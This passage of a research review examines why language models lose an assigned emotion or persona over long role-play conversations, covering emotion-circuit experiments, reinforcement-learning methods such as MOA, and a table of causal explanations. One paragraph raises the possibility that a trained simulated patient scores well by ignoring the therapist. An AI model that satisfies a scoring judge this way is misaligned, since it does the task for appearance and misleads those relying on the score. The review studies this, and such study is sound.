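
A reasonable update is hard to distinguish from a failure because it depends on what the directive permits. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* provides some experimental evidence that events affect which emotions a model expresses, since the researchers varied the outcome of each event but used the same emotion circuit. These are the results for Qwen:

| Outcome of the event | Anger | Sadness | Happiness |
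|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 7.5% | 31.9% | 100% |
| Neutral | 8.1% | 42.5% | 100% |
| Bad | 39.4% | 95.6% | 60.0% |

The same intervention produced anger about five times as often after bad events as after good ones. If an assigned emotion works similarly, Dana's anger might be harder to maintain after a refund, even under a fixed directive. Prompting may be less sensitive to whether the event is good or bad, because the instruction "Always reply in anger" worked on all of Llama's test items, including the good news.

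The results come from single replies, so they don't show how a model reacts when an event happens midway through a conversation. A researcher could test this by running the same angry conversation for five exchanges and then continuing it in two ways, once with a refund and once with an equally polite refusal. Any difference between Dana's next replies would come from the refund.

### Training a character to stay in role

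Researchers can also try to prevent the loss without knowing its cause. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas* used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A judge model scored each line on how well it agreed with the character's description, and the training conversations were 10 to 60 turns long.

After training, Llama 3.1 8B's consistency with its description rose by 37.6% for simulated patients, 20.6% for students and 58.5% in open-ended conversation. It stayed high in the longer conversations. This is evidence that long conversations don't make drift inevitable, because the same model became much more consistent without a change to its basic design. Attention could still be involved, since training may have changed how the model distributes it.

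The gains are partly due to the researchers training and testing the model with the same score. Human ratings of a small number of conversations supported the improvement. But the score doesn't measure whether the therapist has said something that ought to help, and the researchers acknowledge that it may penalise justified changes of tone. A simulated patient trained this way could stay depressed because the model holds the role well or because it has learned to ignore the therapist. The second possibility is worth checking because the trained model tended to leave questions unanswered in *PICON*.

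*MOA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains role-playing models on three scores at once: basic conversation, knowledge of the character, and style, which includes tone. These goals can conflict because long, well-organised answers tend to score well for knowledge but often don't sound like the character. At each step, *MOA* gives most weight to the score that is rising fastest compared with its recent trend. It then leaves out replies that do badly on that score but well on the others.

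The model also writes a short passage before each reply about what the character feels, knows and wants. On PersonaGym, a role-play test with a maximum score of 5, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 achieved these averages:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Example conversations only | 4.58 |
| Plus ordinary reinforcement learning | 4.34 |
| Plus reinforcement learning with the written thoughts and examples from a stronger model | 4.70 |
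| Plus the full *MOA* method | 4.75 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model worse. Most of the recovery came from the written thoughts and the stronger model's examples, and the new way of balancing the scores added only 0.05. For Dana, the written thoughts could serve as a reminder, since the model would state how she feels before every message. But Liao and colleagues didn't test an assigned emotion under pressure, so it isn't clear that the reminder would keep her angry. Like ResistClient's training in plausible reactions, these methods show that training can improve a character, but they don't explain why the untrained character failed.

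### Which explanations have causal support

The explanations all have some experimental support, but much of it concerns roles or instructions in general:

| Explanation | Best causal evidence | What still rests on correlation or guesswork |
|---|---|---|
| Fading directive | More attention to the system prompt improves obedience | That falling attention causes the original loss |
| Return to default | Moving a model along the Assistant Axis changes how readily it takes on a role | That the same movement explains the loss of an assigned emotion |
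| Resistance to hostile roles | Preference training made OLMo less faithful to immoral characters | That safety training suppresses anger itself |
| Imitation | Models adopt the instructions of randomly assigned partners | That a calm character catches a partner's anger |
| Reasonable updating | The outcome of an event changes how often the same emotion circuit works | That models soften over a conversation for good reasons |

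Confusion about the speaker has the cleanest evidence, because *SPASM* changed only the labels. It is also the easiest problem to fix. Return to default is probably the best general explanation for why an angry character becomes polite with a neutral partner, since several kinds of measurement support it. It can't explain why a calm character becomes angry. Imitation and reasonable updating are the obvious candidates for that change.

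None of these interventions was tested on an assigned emotion over many turns while the other party tried to change it. If a model playing Dana softens after a kind but unhelpful message, we can't tell from the current evidence whether the model copied the agent's tone or returned to its own.
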